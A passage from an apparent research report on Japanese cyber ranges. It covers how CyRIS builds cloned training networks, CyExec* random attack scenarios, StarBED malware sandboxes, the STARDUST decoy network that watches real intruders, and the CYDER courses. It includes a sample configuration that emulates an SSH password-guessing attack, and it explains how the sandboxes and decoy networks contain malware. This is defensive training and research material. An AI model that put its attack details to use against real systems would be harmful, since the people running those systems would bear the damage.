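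The other claim is that CYDERANGE was a "world first". NICT applied this to the whole system in 2018, and only to the automatic generation of scenarios in 2022. Even the narrower claim depends on what counts as a scenario. Nakata and Otsuka's *CyExec∗* describes SecGen, a publicly available tool from 2017 that already generated random vulnerable machines and security puzzles. SecGen did not generate a full incident with a background story and a sequence of response tasks, so NICT may have been the first to automate that. But NICT has not explained how its generator works. It may well assemble scenarios from parts that experts wrote beforehand, which would be useful but less remarkable than the claim suggests.

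There is better evidence that NICT used CYDERANGE. In FY2018 the institute ran separate versions of one course for finance, transport, medicine, education and general business, and said the system had let it develop them quickly. Developing them by hand in one year would have been a lot of work.

It is harder to find out what runs today, because since August 2022 NICT has not clearly described CYDERANGE in use. In *Co-Nexus C* (2024), Satoh described a NICT service that lends exercise networks and teaching material to outside trainers. Trainees reach their machines through a web browser, and a firewall keeps their experiments off the internet. Forty-seven companies, universities and public bodies had joined by June 2024. In *日本のサイバーセキュリティの結節点 “CYNEX”*, Inoue also calls the service CYROP, for Cyber Range Open Platform. The material includes parts of CYDER as well as penetration testing, in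 which trainees break into a system with permission, so at least some of these networks need exploitable weaknesses. However, Satoh does not mention CYDERANGE.

A CYDER leaflet from NICT (2026) still describes a virtual environment that imitates an organisation's network, which a team of up to four people shares. Software evidently builds these environments, probably CYDERANGE or a descendant.

### CyRIS: from a text file to a network

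JAIST has published far more about its own tools. CyRIS (Cyber Range Instantiation System) builds the network. CyTrONE, the larger framework around it, lets an instructor choose an exercise and gives trainees their questions. Both are open source, unlike Alfons.

CyRIS builds the network that an instructor describes in a text file. *On Automatic Cyber Range Instantiation for Facilitating Security Training* (Pham, 2017) lists all the keywords the file can use. The example below describes a very small office with a clerk's PC and a file server, and specifies eight copies, one for each group in a class. It leaves out some required lines, such as the physical server's address and the location of the disk images.

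```
- guest_settings:
  - id: clerkpc
    tasks:
    - add_account:
      - account: tanaka
        passwd: sakura2017
    - emulate_attack:
      - attack_type: ssh_attack
        target_account: tanaka
        attempt_number: 200
  - id: fileserver
    tasks:
    - copy_content:
      - src: /exercise/payroll.csv
        dst: /srv/shared
- clone_settings:
  - range_id: 12
    hosts:
    - host_id: host_1
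      instance_number: 8
      guests:
      - guest_id: clerkpc
        number: 1
      - guest_id: fileserver
        number: 1
      topology:
      - type: custom
        networks:
        - name: office
          members: clerkpc.eth0, fileserver.eth0
```

The first half says what each machine should contain. The second half says how many copies to make and which machines to connect. CyRIS turns the file into a network in three stages:

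1. **Preparation.** The instructor has already made a plain disk image for each of the two machines. CyRIS copies the images to a working folder, starts both as virtual machines and sets their names and remote access.
2. **Content.** CyRIS creates Tanaka's account on the PC and copies the payroll file to the file server. It then really attacks the PC, with 200 attempts to guess Tanaka's password over SSH, the usual way of logging in to a Linux machine from elsewhere.
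3. **Cloning.** CyRIS makes eight copies of each finished machine. It connects each PC to its own file server through a virtual bridge, which is a network switch imitated in software, and derives the machines' addresses from the range number, 12. Every group gets a random password and an encrypted connection to its PC.

CyRIS then emails the instructor the login details. The class has 16 virtual machines in eight separate networks, each with the same payroll file and the same 200 failed logins. Judging by JAIST's timings for two-machine exercises, the whole build would take seven or eight minutes on the servers of that time.

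The attack in the second stage is the main difference from Alfons. With Alfons, the instructor has to produce a log of failed logins separately and insert it as a file. Pham points out that this can give the exercise away. Linux records failed logins in more than one place, so a trainee who reads the usual log file would find the inserted attack, while one who runs the command "lastb" would find nothing. Actually running the attack leaves both records with recent dates, whereas a log from last year's course becomes less plausible as it ages.

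CyRIS can also flood a machine with traffic, record the attack in a file and mix it with a low, medium or high amount of ordinary traffic. Instead of real malware, it provides a harmless program that has a suspicious name and either uses some processor time or waits for a connection.

CyRIS had serious gaps in 2017. It could install content only on CentOS 7, a version of Linux, although most office PCs run Windows. It had no built-in way to emulate attacks through a browser. Its virtual bridges do not connect to anything outside the physical server, which is good for isolation but means that each copy of a network has to fit on one server. That limit would matter less on StarBED's present machines, which have seven times as much memory as the ones JAIST used.

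### What CyTrONE adds

CyTrONE reads the questions, answers and hints from a second text file and loads them into Moodle, a widely used online learning system. In one sample exercise, the trainee takes over from a system administrator who has left, and must first give the exact version of the PC's operating-system kernel. Moodle compares the reply with a stored answer. This works for questions with one correct reply, but it can't grade a team's cooperation or a report to management, both of which are part of incident response.

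Beuran and colleagues also built an interactive mode. A trainee asks for a machine with a particular known weakness and then requests an attack on it. CyTrONE launches the attack with Metasploit, a standard collection of attack programs, and reports whether it succeeded. The trainee investigates, repairs the weakness and requests the same attack again to check that it now fails.

Four students from a technical college in Tokyo tried CyTrONE during an internship in March 2017. Each set out to build a network with a vulnerable website and succeeded, despite trouble configuring the web server. Before the system's public release in May, they also found some minor faults that appeared when several people used it at once. The trial was a weak test of usability because the interns were motivated and had the developers nearby.

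### Build times with up to 600 machines

JAIST ran its timing experiments on StarBED, with up to 30 servers and two exercises. Level 1 needed one virtual desktop per trainee, and Level 2 needed a desktop and a web server. Each server had eight processor cores, 72 gigabytes of memory and a one-gigabit network connection. One server, the master, prepared the machines and sent the finished images to the others.

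Beuran and colleagues first kept the number of virtual machines at 20 and spread them over one, two, five or ten servers, running each test five times. Preparation took 1.1 minutes for Level 1 and 2.2 minutes for Level 2, and installing the content took another 2.6 and 3.8 minutes respectively. These times hardly varied because the master did this work once, regardless of the number of copies.

For such a small class, adding servers made the build slower. Cloning took about a minute on a single server, because the master did not have to send anything. It took at least four minutes with two servers, and with ten it took 4.5 minutes for Level 1 and six for Level 2.

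In the second series they put 20 virtual machines on every server and increased the number of servers to 30. The table compares the largest builds with two smaller ones, including Alfons's.

| Software and network | Virtual machines | Physical servers | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfons, four-team contest | 21 | 5 | 113 minutes (median) |
| CyRIS, imitation of that contest | 20 | 4 | 13 minutes |
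| CyTrONE with CyRIS, Level 1 | 600 | 30 | under 15 minutes |
| CyTrONE with CyRIS, Level 2 | 600 | 30 | about 22 minutes |

For Level 1, the total time roughly tripled between 20 machines on one server and 600 machines on thirty. The researchers call the growth in cloning time exponential, which makes it sound worse than it was. Cloning took longer because the master server's network connection had to carry a copy of every image to every other server. SpringOS had the same bottleneck in 2010. The researchers suggested letting each server build its own machines, but noted that giving every server the necessary access to outside software repositories could be a security risk. Faster connections, such as those on StarBED's present servers, would also help.

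A hundred copies of the ten-machine office would be a larger build than any JAIST tested, and would need up to ten different images, compared with two in Level 2. The results suggest that a build of that size is feasible in about an hour on modern servers, but nobody in these studies tried it.

The row for CyRIS's imitation of the Alfons contest should be read with caution. Pham compared CyRIS's 794 seconds with Alfons's 6,508 and concluded that CyRIS was more efficient. But the Alfons figure was its fastest run, not its median, and the servers were different. Pham also had to guess what software the original contest machines contained.

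The biggest problem with the comparison is that Alfons's time includes installing hypervisors, which JAIST's servers already had. Without that step, Alfons built one team's network in about 17 minutes. If it had built all four in parallel, the times might have been 17 minutes and 13, instead of differing by a factor of eight. So the comparison mostly shows the value of working in parallel and having the servers ready, and gives very little evidence about which design is better.

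Building the network is also a small part of the work. Beuran and colleagues estimate from experience that installing CyTrONE takes a technically competent person several hours, changing an existing question takes a couple of hours, and writing an original one takes up to a day. If these figures are roughly right, an instructor might spend two weeks writing ten original questions and twenty minutes building the network.

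### CyExec* and random scenarios

Identical copies of an exercise are fair to trainees, but they make cheating easy. One group can overhear another's answer, and solutions to old exercises end up on the internet. CyExec*, from the Institute of Information Security in Yokohama, gives groups different routes through the same incident.

Nakata and Otsuka treat a scenario as a chain of milestones, such as "malware is on the PC" or "the attacker can run commands on the server". Several attack methods can lead from one milestone to the next. Malware might reach the PC by email or from a rogue website, for example. The possible chains form a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier point. Each path from start to finish is a different scenario.

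If each milestone can be reached by a fixed set of methods, the number of scenarios is found by multiplying the number of methods for each milestone. Two milestones with two methods each give 2 × 2 = 4 scenarios. Five milestones with three methods each would give 243, but scenario writers would need to write only 15 attack steps. Nakata and Otsuka ran the four scenarios and reported that all of them worked.

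The weak point is the assumption that different methods lead to the same milestone. Nakata and Otsuka treat seven attacks on Metasploitable2, a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine, as interchangeable on the grounds that each lets the attacker run commands with full administrator rights. On a standard Metasploitable2, however, the attack on one of the seven programs, distccd, gives only a restricted account, so a group using it would need an extra step. A little unevenness is acceptable in teaching, but in a test that compares AI agents it could be mistaken for a difference in ability.

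CyExec* uses containers instead of virtual machines. A container is an isolated group of programs that shares the core of the host's operating system, so it starts faster and takes less memory than a virtual machine, which imitates a complete computer. Nakata and Otsuka write in their abstract that CyExec* needs a third of SecGen's memory, a quarter of its processor load and a tenth of its storage, but in their results section they put memory at less than half and processor load at less than a third. The two systems were also running different exercises, CyExec* with six containers and SecGen with one virtual machine. The saving is probably real, since CyExec* used less while running more, but its size is uncertain.

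Sharing the core has drawbacks for break-in experiments. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the core may escape into the host and reach every other container, and a Linux host can't run Windows containers. There is also no evidence yet that random scenarios help people learn. Nakata and Otsuka planned to test this with students, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented them from gathering a class.

JAIST tried a simpler remedy for cheating, which keeps the attack the same but changes the correct answers. According to the WIDE Project, in 2019 its researchers presented an update to JAIST's tools that can base an answer on a detail set only when the network is built, such as a machine's address. Participants who copy a neighbour's answer will then get it wrong, although knowing the neighbour's method would still help them.

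### Checking the finished network

Timing a build doesn't show whether the network is correct. CyRIS checks its work by logging the messages from every step and searching the logs for errors at the end. This would catch a program that failed to install, but not a valid instruction that the instructor gave by mistake.

Pham's thesis says that a short sample description will emulate a DDoS attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, but the sample mistakenly specifies a password-guessing attack. It also misspells one of the keywords. The software might have stopped at the misspelling, but it would have produced the wrong attack without reporting an error. A mistake like that can go unnoticed in a description of ten machines if it can go unnoticed in an example of about thirty lines.

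A mistake in the description or the original image ends up in every copy. Cloning can also add faults to some copies, for instance when a transfer breaks off or a service fails to start. The tests of Alfons, CyRIS and CyTrONE report no failure rates, but even a low rate would matter. If each machine independently had a 1 per cent chance of a fault, about 10 per cent of the copies of a ten-machine office would contain at least one faulty machine (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Trainees can ask a tutor for help, but an AI agent that meets a broken server fails, and the experimenters may count that against the agent.

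CyTrONE's interactive mode suggests a better check: before an exercise, operators could run the intended attack against every copy, confirm that it works from start to finish, and then restore the original images. They would still have to look for unintended routes. Pham's full sample description copies setup scripts into a folder named "cyberrange" on the trainee's machine and runs them there. Unless the instructor deletes the scripts, anyone who lists the folders can read how the exercise was made. Alfons avoids this leak by editing the disk from outside, but it can't stop an operator from inserting the wrong file.

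Realism is even harder to test. People print, browse and mistype their passwords all day on an office network, but a newly built copy has no such activity unless something imitates them. Pham, Blanc and Debar (2018) proposed cloning an organisation's working network together with its legitimate traffic, but they had only begun to build a prototype. Nobody in the timing tests asked an experienced investigator or attacker whether the finished network was convincing.

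## Observations of people and malware attacking emulated networks

StarBED's designers expected from the start that it would host attackers. In slides from the first project (2002 to 2005), which the WIDE Project put online, Shinoda listed studies of denial-of-service floods and the spread of computer viruses, both to be run on an emulated internet with no connection to the real one. He also suggested a honeypot the size of a whole network. A honeypot is a decoy that researchers leave open to intruders to watch them, so he noted that this one could not be isolated.

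NICT later carried out some version of all three ideas and hosted contests and courses in which people attacked emulated networks. Unlike build times, these trials give some idea of whether such a network can contain an attacker and is realistic enough to keep the attacker interested.

### Live malware on StarBED

Malware that tries to avoid laboratories may check for signs of a virtual machine or test whether it can reach a well-known website. *Design and Implementation of an Isolated Sandbox with Mimetic Internet* (Miwa, Miyachi and colleagues, about 2007) described a StarBED prototype designed to pass both checks.

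The researchers disconnected the laboratory completely from the internet because they did not trust a filter to let out the malware's harmless checks for a connection while keeping its attacks in. To satisfy those checks, they built a "mimetic internet" with imitations of Google, Yahoo!, Microsoft's website and a public time server. It also included a small local site with its own mail and web servers, and artificial delays on the links. They ran the malware on a physical server because hiding the signs of a virtual machine would have meant an endless contest with malware writers.

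Each test server had two operating systems. In Linux, it restored a clean copy of Windows from a disk image and received a malware sample. It then restarted in Windows to run the malware, and returned to Linux so operators could collect the logs. Miwa wrote in *Reproduction and Emulation Technologies for Researches on Secure Networking* (2011) that the server had no connection to the management network while the malware was running. StarBED's general design papers mention no barrier between servers on that network, so Miwa's account is evidence that a careful user could create one.

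The researchers checked the sandbox's separation with a network scanner, which finds ordinary open routes but reveals little about what a determined attacker could do. The NICT researchers Miwa, Kadobayashi and Shinoda had defined levels of containment in *Design and Implementation of an Isolated Sandbox used to Analyze Malware* and rated their own earlier sandboxes against them.

Restoring a physical server is slow, so the plan was to run many sandboxes side by side, which NICT did for teaching. For three years from 2008, students studied live malware on StarBED in about 15 isolated environments, including spares. A student picked an incident from a menu, the software loaded and started the malware, and the student reported the type of attack and how to respond. Few other uses of StarBED come as close to running many attackers at once in separate copies of a network. Miwa gives no figures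 for students or malware samples, and mentions no escapes but does not state that none occurred. The same software also ran samples automatically, one after another, and some academic conferences adopted the recordings as shared research data.

Miwa acknowledged that the fake internet had a limit. It was enough for malware that only checked whether it could reach Google, but a lot of malware downloads further programs or waits for commands from its operator, and neither can reach it in a sealed laboratory.

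Defences against denial-of-service attacks may have to operate across many internet providers, and researchers cannot use the whole internet for a test. Miwa's group therefore used StarBED to emulate 10,000 of the independently run networks that make up the internet, about a third of the total at the time. A single virtual machine acting as a router represented each network. The emulation was larger than the 7,000-unit IntraPOLICE II test, though its nodes were much simpler than office PCs. Researchers used it to prepare for field trials of a method for tracing attack traffic back to its source across several providers.

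An emulated network built from virtual machines is good for checking routes but poor for measuring speed. *Outfitting an Inter-AS Topology to a Network Emulation TestBed* states that, in tests of denial-of-service defences, virtual machines are unsuitable for measuring real software performance, and that a testbed typically has only tens or hundreds of physical servers.

### STARDUST, an imitation company for real intruders

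STARDUST is NICT's version of the honeypot Shinoda had in mind. It imitates a company's network so that researchers can watch what intruders do after malware gives them control of a PC. NICT announced it in 2017 as a way to study attackers in real time without affecting real networks. A STARDUST network has to stay connected to the internet because the intruders send their commands from outside.

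The analysts first study a malware sample and check that the server controlling it still responds. Then they build the network, run the malware on one of its office PCs as if an employee had opened an attachment, and wait for the intruder to act. The intruder therefore starts with control of one PC, much like the AI agent in the payroll example.

Tsuda, Tomine and colleagues (2017) described the original system in *STARDUST*. Alfons built its networks, and analysts could add details as small as browser bookmarks and desktop wallpaper. A network of four virtual machines took 17 minutes to build on average, one of 14 took 69 minutes and one of 24 took just under two hours.

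The current version, STARDUST NxtGen, has been in service since October 2023. A later paper, also titled *STARDUST* (Kanaya, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), reports that the software that builds its networks can handle several hundred virtual machines, and that it builds a network of about 100 in a few hours instead of several days. The software installs each server by following the steps an ordinary engineer would take. This is slower than it could be, but it avoids settings files that were obviously written by a program, which can give a decoy away.

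NxtGen also tests the networks it builds, more thoroughly than Alfons or CyRIS did. A network of standard size gets 171 automatic checks and six manual ones. They cover the machines' addresses and services, whether the machines can use each other's services, and whether the recordings arrive. One check confirms that a network cannot reach the others running beside it. Kanaya and colleagues explain that NICT needs these checks because a software package may be corrupt, an update may change the format of a settings file, and Windows occasionally fails to activate its licence. They don't give the failure rate.

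NICT has not published how many networks can run at once. The original STARDUST had a limit because engineers wired its network by hand and VLAN numbers could run out. NxtGen creates its networks in software, and in early 2026 NICT said only that several can run simultaneously. According to Yasuda, Sato and Mouri (2025), in *Co-Nexus A*, NICT had lent the system to 26 organisations by June 2024, but they may not all have used it at the same time.

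#### Watching without being noticed

Analysis tools on an office PC would alert an intruder, so STARDUST does most of its recording from outside the machines. It copies all network traffic and takes a screenshot of each virtual PC every two seconds. The office PCs contain one recording program, but in the original system it was a commercial security product that a real company might install. NxtGen can also copy a PC's virtual disk while the intruder is using the PC.

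A newer function lets analysts access an isolated machine through the software that runs it, without using the network. They can save the contents of its memory at a chosen moment, or add a more tempting file to keep the intruder interested. Changing the network in response to the intruder helps analysts gather intelligence, but Kanaya, Tsuda and colleagues (2018), in *Data Modeling and Normalization for Active Monitoring of Cyber Attacks*, acknowledged that this kind of trial and error biases the data and makes it hard to analyse several cases together.

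#### Keeping the harm inside

Intruders can act freely within the imitation company. Their internet traffic passes through a gateway that looks for and blocks floods and attempts to infect other computers. Sometimes the traffic then leaves through a real organisation's connection, so that the intruder sees the expected victim's address. The decoy machines cannot reach that organisation's own computers. Kanaya and colleagues write that an intruder who realises the network is a decoy still cannot attack STARDUST's own servers from inside it.

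A filter like this can only block what it recognises. Miwa and colleagues avoided this risk on StarBED by disconnecting it completely, and accepted less realistic behaviour as a result. STARDUST's developers accepted some risk because they were studying the person giving the orders. Nobody outside NICT appears to have published a test of the filter.

#### Does it run on StarBED?

STARDUST probably runs on its own hardware. Both main papers describe servers running VMware, a commercial virtualisation product, with shared storage, and neither names StarBED as the host. A decoy that must stay online for weeks would also be a poor fit for a testbed that lends servers for limited periods. The two projects share people and software. Researchers in Nomi developed Alfons, and several of them helped to develop STARDUST. But STARDUST's successes are better evidence of NICT's methods than of StarBED's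 machines.

### What the intruders did

Tsuda and colleagues reported four cases, each on a network of about 18 virtual machines.

| Start | Campaign | Documents and mail on the network | Length of observation | Commands by the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Blue Termite | None | Under a day | 13 |
| March 2016 | DragonOK | Yes | 17 days | 27, in about 30 minutes |
| May 2016 | DragonOK | Yes | 4 days | 36, in about 15 minutes |
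| August 2016 | DragonOK | Yes | 43 days | 54, then more through a second program |

In August 2015, an intruder looked around an empty desktop, then tried to erase the disk and shut the PC down. Tsuda and colleagues suspected that the intruder had realised the environment was a laboratory. They concluded that a decoy needs signs of daily life, and before the next case they added a staff list, some mail and folders with names such as "important documents".

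The researchers may well be right, but the cases don't prove it. The documents arrived at the same time as a different group of attackers, so DragonOK may simply have been less suspicious. The researchers also compared their 43 days with about six hours in an earlier study by others, but the difference probably reflects the malware as much as the quality of the network.

In March 2016 the intruder was active for only half an hour in 17 days of observation. Misspelt commands, corrections, and a check on a file server right after its name had appeared in a list were clear signs of a person at the keyboard. The intruder of May 2016 used wildcard characters to avoid typing Japanese folder names, and took a copy of the staff list.

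Tsuda and colleagues thought that the DragonOK intruders were following a manual. They counted how often each intruder used each standard Windows command and calculated the correlations. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 between the three DragonOK cases, and from 0.16 to 0.38 between DragonOK and Blue Termite. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from four cases, one of which ended after 13 commands. In symposium slides, NICT (2018) suggested, with a question mark, that these supposedly advanced attackers were not very advanced.

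NICT has run many more samples since then. Yasuda and colleagues describe an effort that collected 90,379 malicious emails from September 2023 to mid-February 2024. The team identified the malware family in 12,468 cases and chose 364 samples for study. It screened 272 of them in a simpler system and ran 49 on STARDUST. NICT's figure of more than 300 analyses a year therefore probably includes the screening.

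Yasuda and colleagues picked out five of the 49. In one, a person operated the malware by hand and brought in a tool not mentioned in published reports on that malware. In another, ransomware encrypted the files on the PC even though the ransomware operators' website was gone and there was no one to pay. A third program tried to spread to outside computers, which the team had expected and prepared for.

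*Executing RATs in a Long-Term Observable Customized Online Sandbox* (Hiruta, Umemura and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete figures. A RAT, or remote access tool, is malware that lets an intruder operate someone else's computer. The researchers ran 41 samples collected between May and October 2024. Of these, 14 reached the server that controlled them, and 10 of those 14 showed further activity by the intruder. The longest case lasted 35 days.

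The wait for the first activity ranged from one minute to more than 25 hours of connection time, with a median of about three and a half hours. The ten cases produced 55 recorded activities in roughly 818 hours of connection, or about one every 15 hours. Some of these activities may have been automated. In one case, passwords were stolen on 12 days, and on most of the later days the theft apparently began within minutes of the malware connecting, which looks more like a script than a person.

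Other intruders were clearly paying attention. One opened documents on the desktop, including a file named "password list". Another used stolen credentials to log in to a Google account, presumably one the researchers had set up as bait. Kanaya and colleagues describe a separate case in which the intruder opened a chat window on the infected PC, asked which country the PC was in and kept sending messages.

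Hiruta and colleagues made the intruders' work easier by turning off Windows' built-in protection and running the malware with administrator rights, but none of the 14 kinds of activity in their summary is a move from one machine to another. The intruders of 2015 and 2016 looked at lists of other machines and browsed shared folders, but the published accounts don't describe any of them taking control of a second computer.

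These cases are fair evidence that a decoy PC can hold a real intruder's interest, at least for a while. They are very weak evidence about the rest of the network, because most intruders hardly touched it. An AI agent ordered to reach a particular server would depend on that part. NICT staff and their partners also chose which samples to run and which cases to describe. They had no control group, such as the same intruder in a real company, and it would hardly be possible to have one with live criminals.

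Researchers can also connect a new defensive product to STARDUST to see whether the product detects a real attacker, and this use might matter more for experiments. NICT's 2018 slides give a detection method from Fujitsu Laboratories as an example.

### Hardening: an online shop under attack

The Hardening contests bring human attackers onto StarBED. Each team takes over an online shop and the office network behind it, and tries to keep the business running while the organisers attack. According to NICT's *Contributions to Cyber Defence Trainings*, a team has six to ten members and manages about 20 machines. The players gather in a place such as Tokyo or Okinawa and work remotely on the servers in Nomi. The organisers attack from the same venue through a separate group of servers inside StarBED.

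NICT's project history lists 18 contests from April 2012 to October 2025. The real number is probably higher, because the list omits a contest named Hardening 10 ValueChain. NICT had already counted six contests before that one. The last three listed took place after April 2023, so they would have used the current servers.

NICT's description of its training work also lists safety tools for such environments. One checks that the environment is still isolated, and another can physically disconnect it if something goes wrong. Others record traffic for later study. Physical disconnection is a last resort that, unlike STARDUST's filter, doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

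Thirteen years of contests are good evidence that StarBED can host networks under active attack, on a fixed date, with players hundreds of kilometres away. It is harder to learn about the attacks themselves, because NICT's history gives dates and names but doesn't record which attacks worked, how often a server failed or whether the isolation alarm ever went off. The attackers also knew the network in advance and had to give every team a fair and interesting contest, rather than trying to win as a criminal would, so their success would be weak evidence of how hard the network was to break into.

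### Cyber Colosseo: trainees as attackers

Cyber Colosseo, the Tokyo 2020 training programme, had trainees carry out attacks as well as defend against them. It began in FY2017 for staff of the organising committee and its contractors, and by 2020 it had seven courses at three levels. The beginners' courses lasted a day and taught incident response. In one intermediate course, trainees attacked an imitation web service and then looked for the effects in its logs.

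The real battles came in the three "pre-advanced" courses, which lasted two days each:

- **Course A** divided the trainees into groups that broke into each other's networks, in the style of a hacking contest. They also studied the logs of the attacks to work out countermeasures.
- **Course B** kept the contest format but turned it into a penetration test with a wider variety of attacks.
- **Course C** had staff and instructors attack an imitation of the organising committee's systems while the trainees defended it.

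NICT wanted defenders to understand how attackers think and how long an attack takes. Its 2020 newsletter contrasts the instant break-ins in films with real ones, which involve "a significant amount of simple work and patience". The trainees varied widely in skill, and many didn't know each other, because the committee was a temporary organisation that kept recruiting. NICT responded in 2018 by adding Colosseo College, a set of 20 supplementary classes.

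Attack-and-defence rounds were still uncommon in Japan at the time. In its FY2017 annual report, NICT attributed this to the need for up-to-date attack data and the difficulty and cost of building the networks. It said StarBED and its own research had let it overcome these problems, but it did not publish the cost or the amount of work.

The number of people who took part is also uncertain. NICT aimed to train 220 people in 2020 and expected the programme to reach hundreds in total by the time of the Games. It made these plans before the Games, and their postponement to 2021 may have changed the numbers.

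Cyber Colosseo is a closer precedent for break-in experiments than CYDER because its trainees try to break into each other's networks, which must therefore have exploitable weaknesses. This means NICT had several copies of a network on StarBED that a person could attack successfully within two days. NICT has not published how many groups broke in or how far they got, so outsiders cannot tell how difficult the networks were.

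NICT's plan to reuse the exercise scenarios in CYDER did not mention the vulnerable networks. Even if NICT still has the disk images, the weaknesses in them are now at least five years old, and anyone reusing the images would have to consider how many solutions have since become public.

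## How CYDER runs, and what attendance records and surveys show

CYDER trainees usually have one day to find out how an attacker got into their office's network, limit the damage and explain the incident to their superiors. NICT's attendance records show how many people have taken part, but they are weak evidence of what the training achieves.

### A day in the exercise

Trainees prepare online. In FY2017 this took 60 to 90 minutes, and NICT divided the material into items of three to five minutes so that people could study between other duties. NICT's 2026 leaflet lists the preparation time as two to five hours.

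On the day of the exercise, trainees work in teams of up to four. They can ask to sit with colleagues, to test their own office's arrangements, or with people from other offices, who may do things differently. Tutors walk around the room and answer questions.

Each team has its own network. MIC's *実践的サイバー防御演習「CYDER」（2024年度の開催予定）* includes a diagram of one, in which a web server and a name server face the internet. Mail and file servers, an account management server and the staff's PCs are behind firewalls. Core systems and research have separate networks.

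According to two notes on the diagram, PCs can reach websites only through a proxy server and get their addresses automatically. The proxy's log is therefore the natural place for an investigator to look for suspicious connections. But because one address may belong to different PCs at different times, a team that finds a suspicious address in the log would still have to check which PC was using it at that moment.

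NICT's *CYDER 2025_Introduction* (2025), a brochure for prospective trainees, follows one incident through all the steps. In the fictional city of Saida, a huge message appears on an employee's PC. Attackers are holding the city's data for ransom and want payment in cryptocurrency.

The team first takes the employee's report and asks what might have set off the message. It then does triage, deciding what to deal with first. The team asks around the office whether other PCs show the same message, and estimates how many are infected and how much of the network to isolate.

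At this stage a real city hall would often pay a security company to examine the logs and files. MIC says the exercise assumes such outside help, and the beginners' course aims partly to teach trainees to read the company's report. Trainees also do some of the searching themselves. In FY2017, for instance, they used the proxy log to find an infected PC that was making unauthorised connections. One participant quoted in the brochure used to leave such work entirely to a contractor, and says the exercise made it possible to discuss it with the contractor as equals.

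To contain the attack, the team then contacts the security company and the police, and isolates parts of the network on their advice. It also has to preserve evidence, remove the malware and get at least a provisional service running. These tasks are difficult to do together, because reinstalling the PC may be the quickest way to get it working again but would destroy traces of the attack.

The team then puts its actions in chronological order and writes a report. Depending on the damage, it may also have to inform the victims, the supervising authority and the public. At the end everyone reviews the response and considers how to prevent similar incidents. In FY2017 each team chose a leader and a note-taker for the closing discussion, talked about how their own offices would have coped under their own security rules, and presented the results to the other teams.

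### The exercise of FY2015

CYDER was originally much smaller, and each session took two days. In *Towards Effective Cybersecurity Education and Training*, Beuran, Chinen and colleagues date its start to September 2013 and describe six or seven sessions a year, with just over 200 people in all. Each team of three or four came from a single organisation. This is partly an insiders' account, because members of the researchers' university, JAIST, helped write the scenarios. The researchers class CYDER as training in analysis, whereas hacking contests mainly teach attack and the Hardening competition mainly teaches defence.

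In FY2015, MIC scheduled six sessions between 26 October and 3 December. About 200 people from about 80 organisations took part, roughly 33 per session. According to MIC, the imitation network ran on 150 StarBED servers.

In the scenario based on the Japan Pension Service attack, staff in Tokyo played the attackers. Trainees had to identify and isolate the PC under attack, use the logs to work out how the attackers had got in and how far the damage went, find a defence against similar attacks, and report to a superior. MIC's summaries give no further detail, so outsiders can't tell how closely the exercise followed the real case.

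It is also unclear whether anyone plays the attacker today. NICT mentions only a simulated attack in its recent brochures. A live attack team for a hundred sessions a year would be expensive, so the organisers probably prepare most of the attack traces in advance.

The one-day format began in 2015 with CYDER Lite, which required less technical skill and ran only twice that year. By FY2017, the exercises normally lasted one day.

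### Whether CYDER still runs on StarBED

CYDER's exercise networks still ran on StarBED in 2024, when CYDERANGE provided each four-person team with more than 100 virtual machines. StarBED's current servers had already replaced the old ones by then, so CYDER has very probably used the current servers.

There is less evidence that CYDER ran on StarBED in 2026. NICT's *【CYDER】地方公共団体向けBコース集合オンライン形式を実施!* (2026), a flyer for an online trial, labels the exercise environment "CYDERANGE2nd". This is evidently a second version of the software, but NICT doesn't say where it runs. CYDER probably still uses StarBED, though NICT could have moved it to dedicated servers without announcing it.

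One class no longer needs much of the testbed. A class of 28 has seven teams and therefore more than 700 virtual machines. If each machine had four gigabytes of memory and they shared disk images, they would fit on about seven of StarBED's 256 servers, whereas the FY2015 exercise used 150 servers. NICT has not published how much memory the virtual machines get, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that CYDER could move to ordinary servers fairly easily.

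### Courses, trainees and fees

CYDER has four group courses and an online course for beginners, Pre-CYDER. The table shows the FY2025 programme.

| Course | Intended trainees | Length | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-CYDER | New IT staff, other employees, managers | 2 to 3 hours | Online |
| A | IT staff with up to two years' experience | 1 day | All 47 prefectures |
| B-1 | More experienced staff of local authorities | 1 day | Eight regions |
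| B-2 | More experienced staff of national bodies and infrastructure companies | 1 day | Tokyo, Nagoya, Osaka |
| C | Staff with three or four years' experience, or who have completed course B | 2 days | Tokyo, Osaka |

The difference between B-1 and B-2 is the network. B-1 imitates the systems specific to local authorities, while B-2 imitates those of an ordinary ministry or company. Anyone eligible can choose either.

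Pre-CYDER consists of short videos and quizzes about real incidents, and participants don't work with a team on an emulated network. NICT also recommends it for senior managers, arguing that skilled IT staff are of limited use if nobody above them understands their warnings. Several municipalities have used it to train ordinary employees.

Only Course C has had trainees carry out attacks. From 2021 to 2023, they used attack tools against a vulnerable website, analysed the attack and then considered how to prevent it, so NICT has built at least one CYDER network with a weakness that can be exploited. In 2024 the scenario changed to a ransomware infection that came in through a VPN device and spread through the domain controller, the server that manages an office's accounts and PCs.

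National bodies generally attend free, but they pay for some combinations of courses taken in the same year. Local authorities pay nothing for course A or Pre-CYDER. The other fees changed considerably in 2026.

| Fee per person, including tax | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local authority, course B | ¥77,000 | ¥19,250 |
| Local authority, course C | ¥121,000 | ¥38,500 |
| Company, course A or B | ¥77,000 | ¥38,500 |
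| Company, course C | ¥121,000 | ¥77,000 |
| Company, Pre-CYDER | ¥11,000 | ¥11,000 |

In FY2023 local authorities paid nothing for any course. NICT then charged them the full company price for course B, and a year later cut it by three quarters. The fee may have discouraged municipalities from attending, but NICT has not published separate attendance figures for course B that would show whether it did.

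### Repeat training and reused scenarios

The R in CYDER stands for "Recurrence", and NICT wants people to retake the exercise regularly. Its 2025 brochure opens with a comic about a city official who took the exercise about three years earlier and feels well prepared. When a colleague reports a strange email, he can't remember what to do first.

Few people repeated a course in the early years. In 2020 the Finance Ministry reviewed the exercises of FY2017 to FY2019 and found that 208 people (2.9 per cent) had taken course A more than once and 329 (4.6 per cent) had taken course B more than once. The ministry argued that NICT therefore hardly needed new scenarios every year and could save money by writing them every few years.

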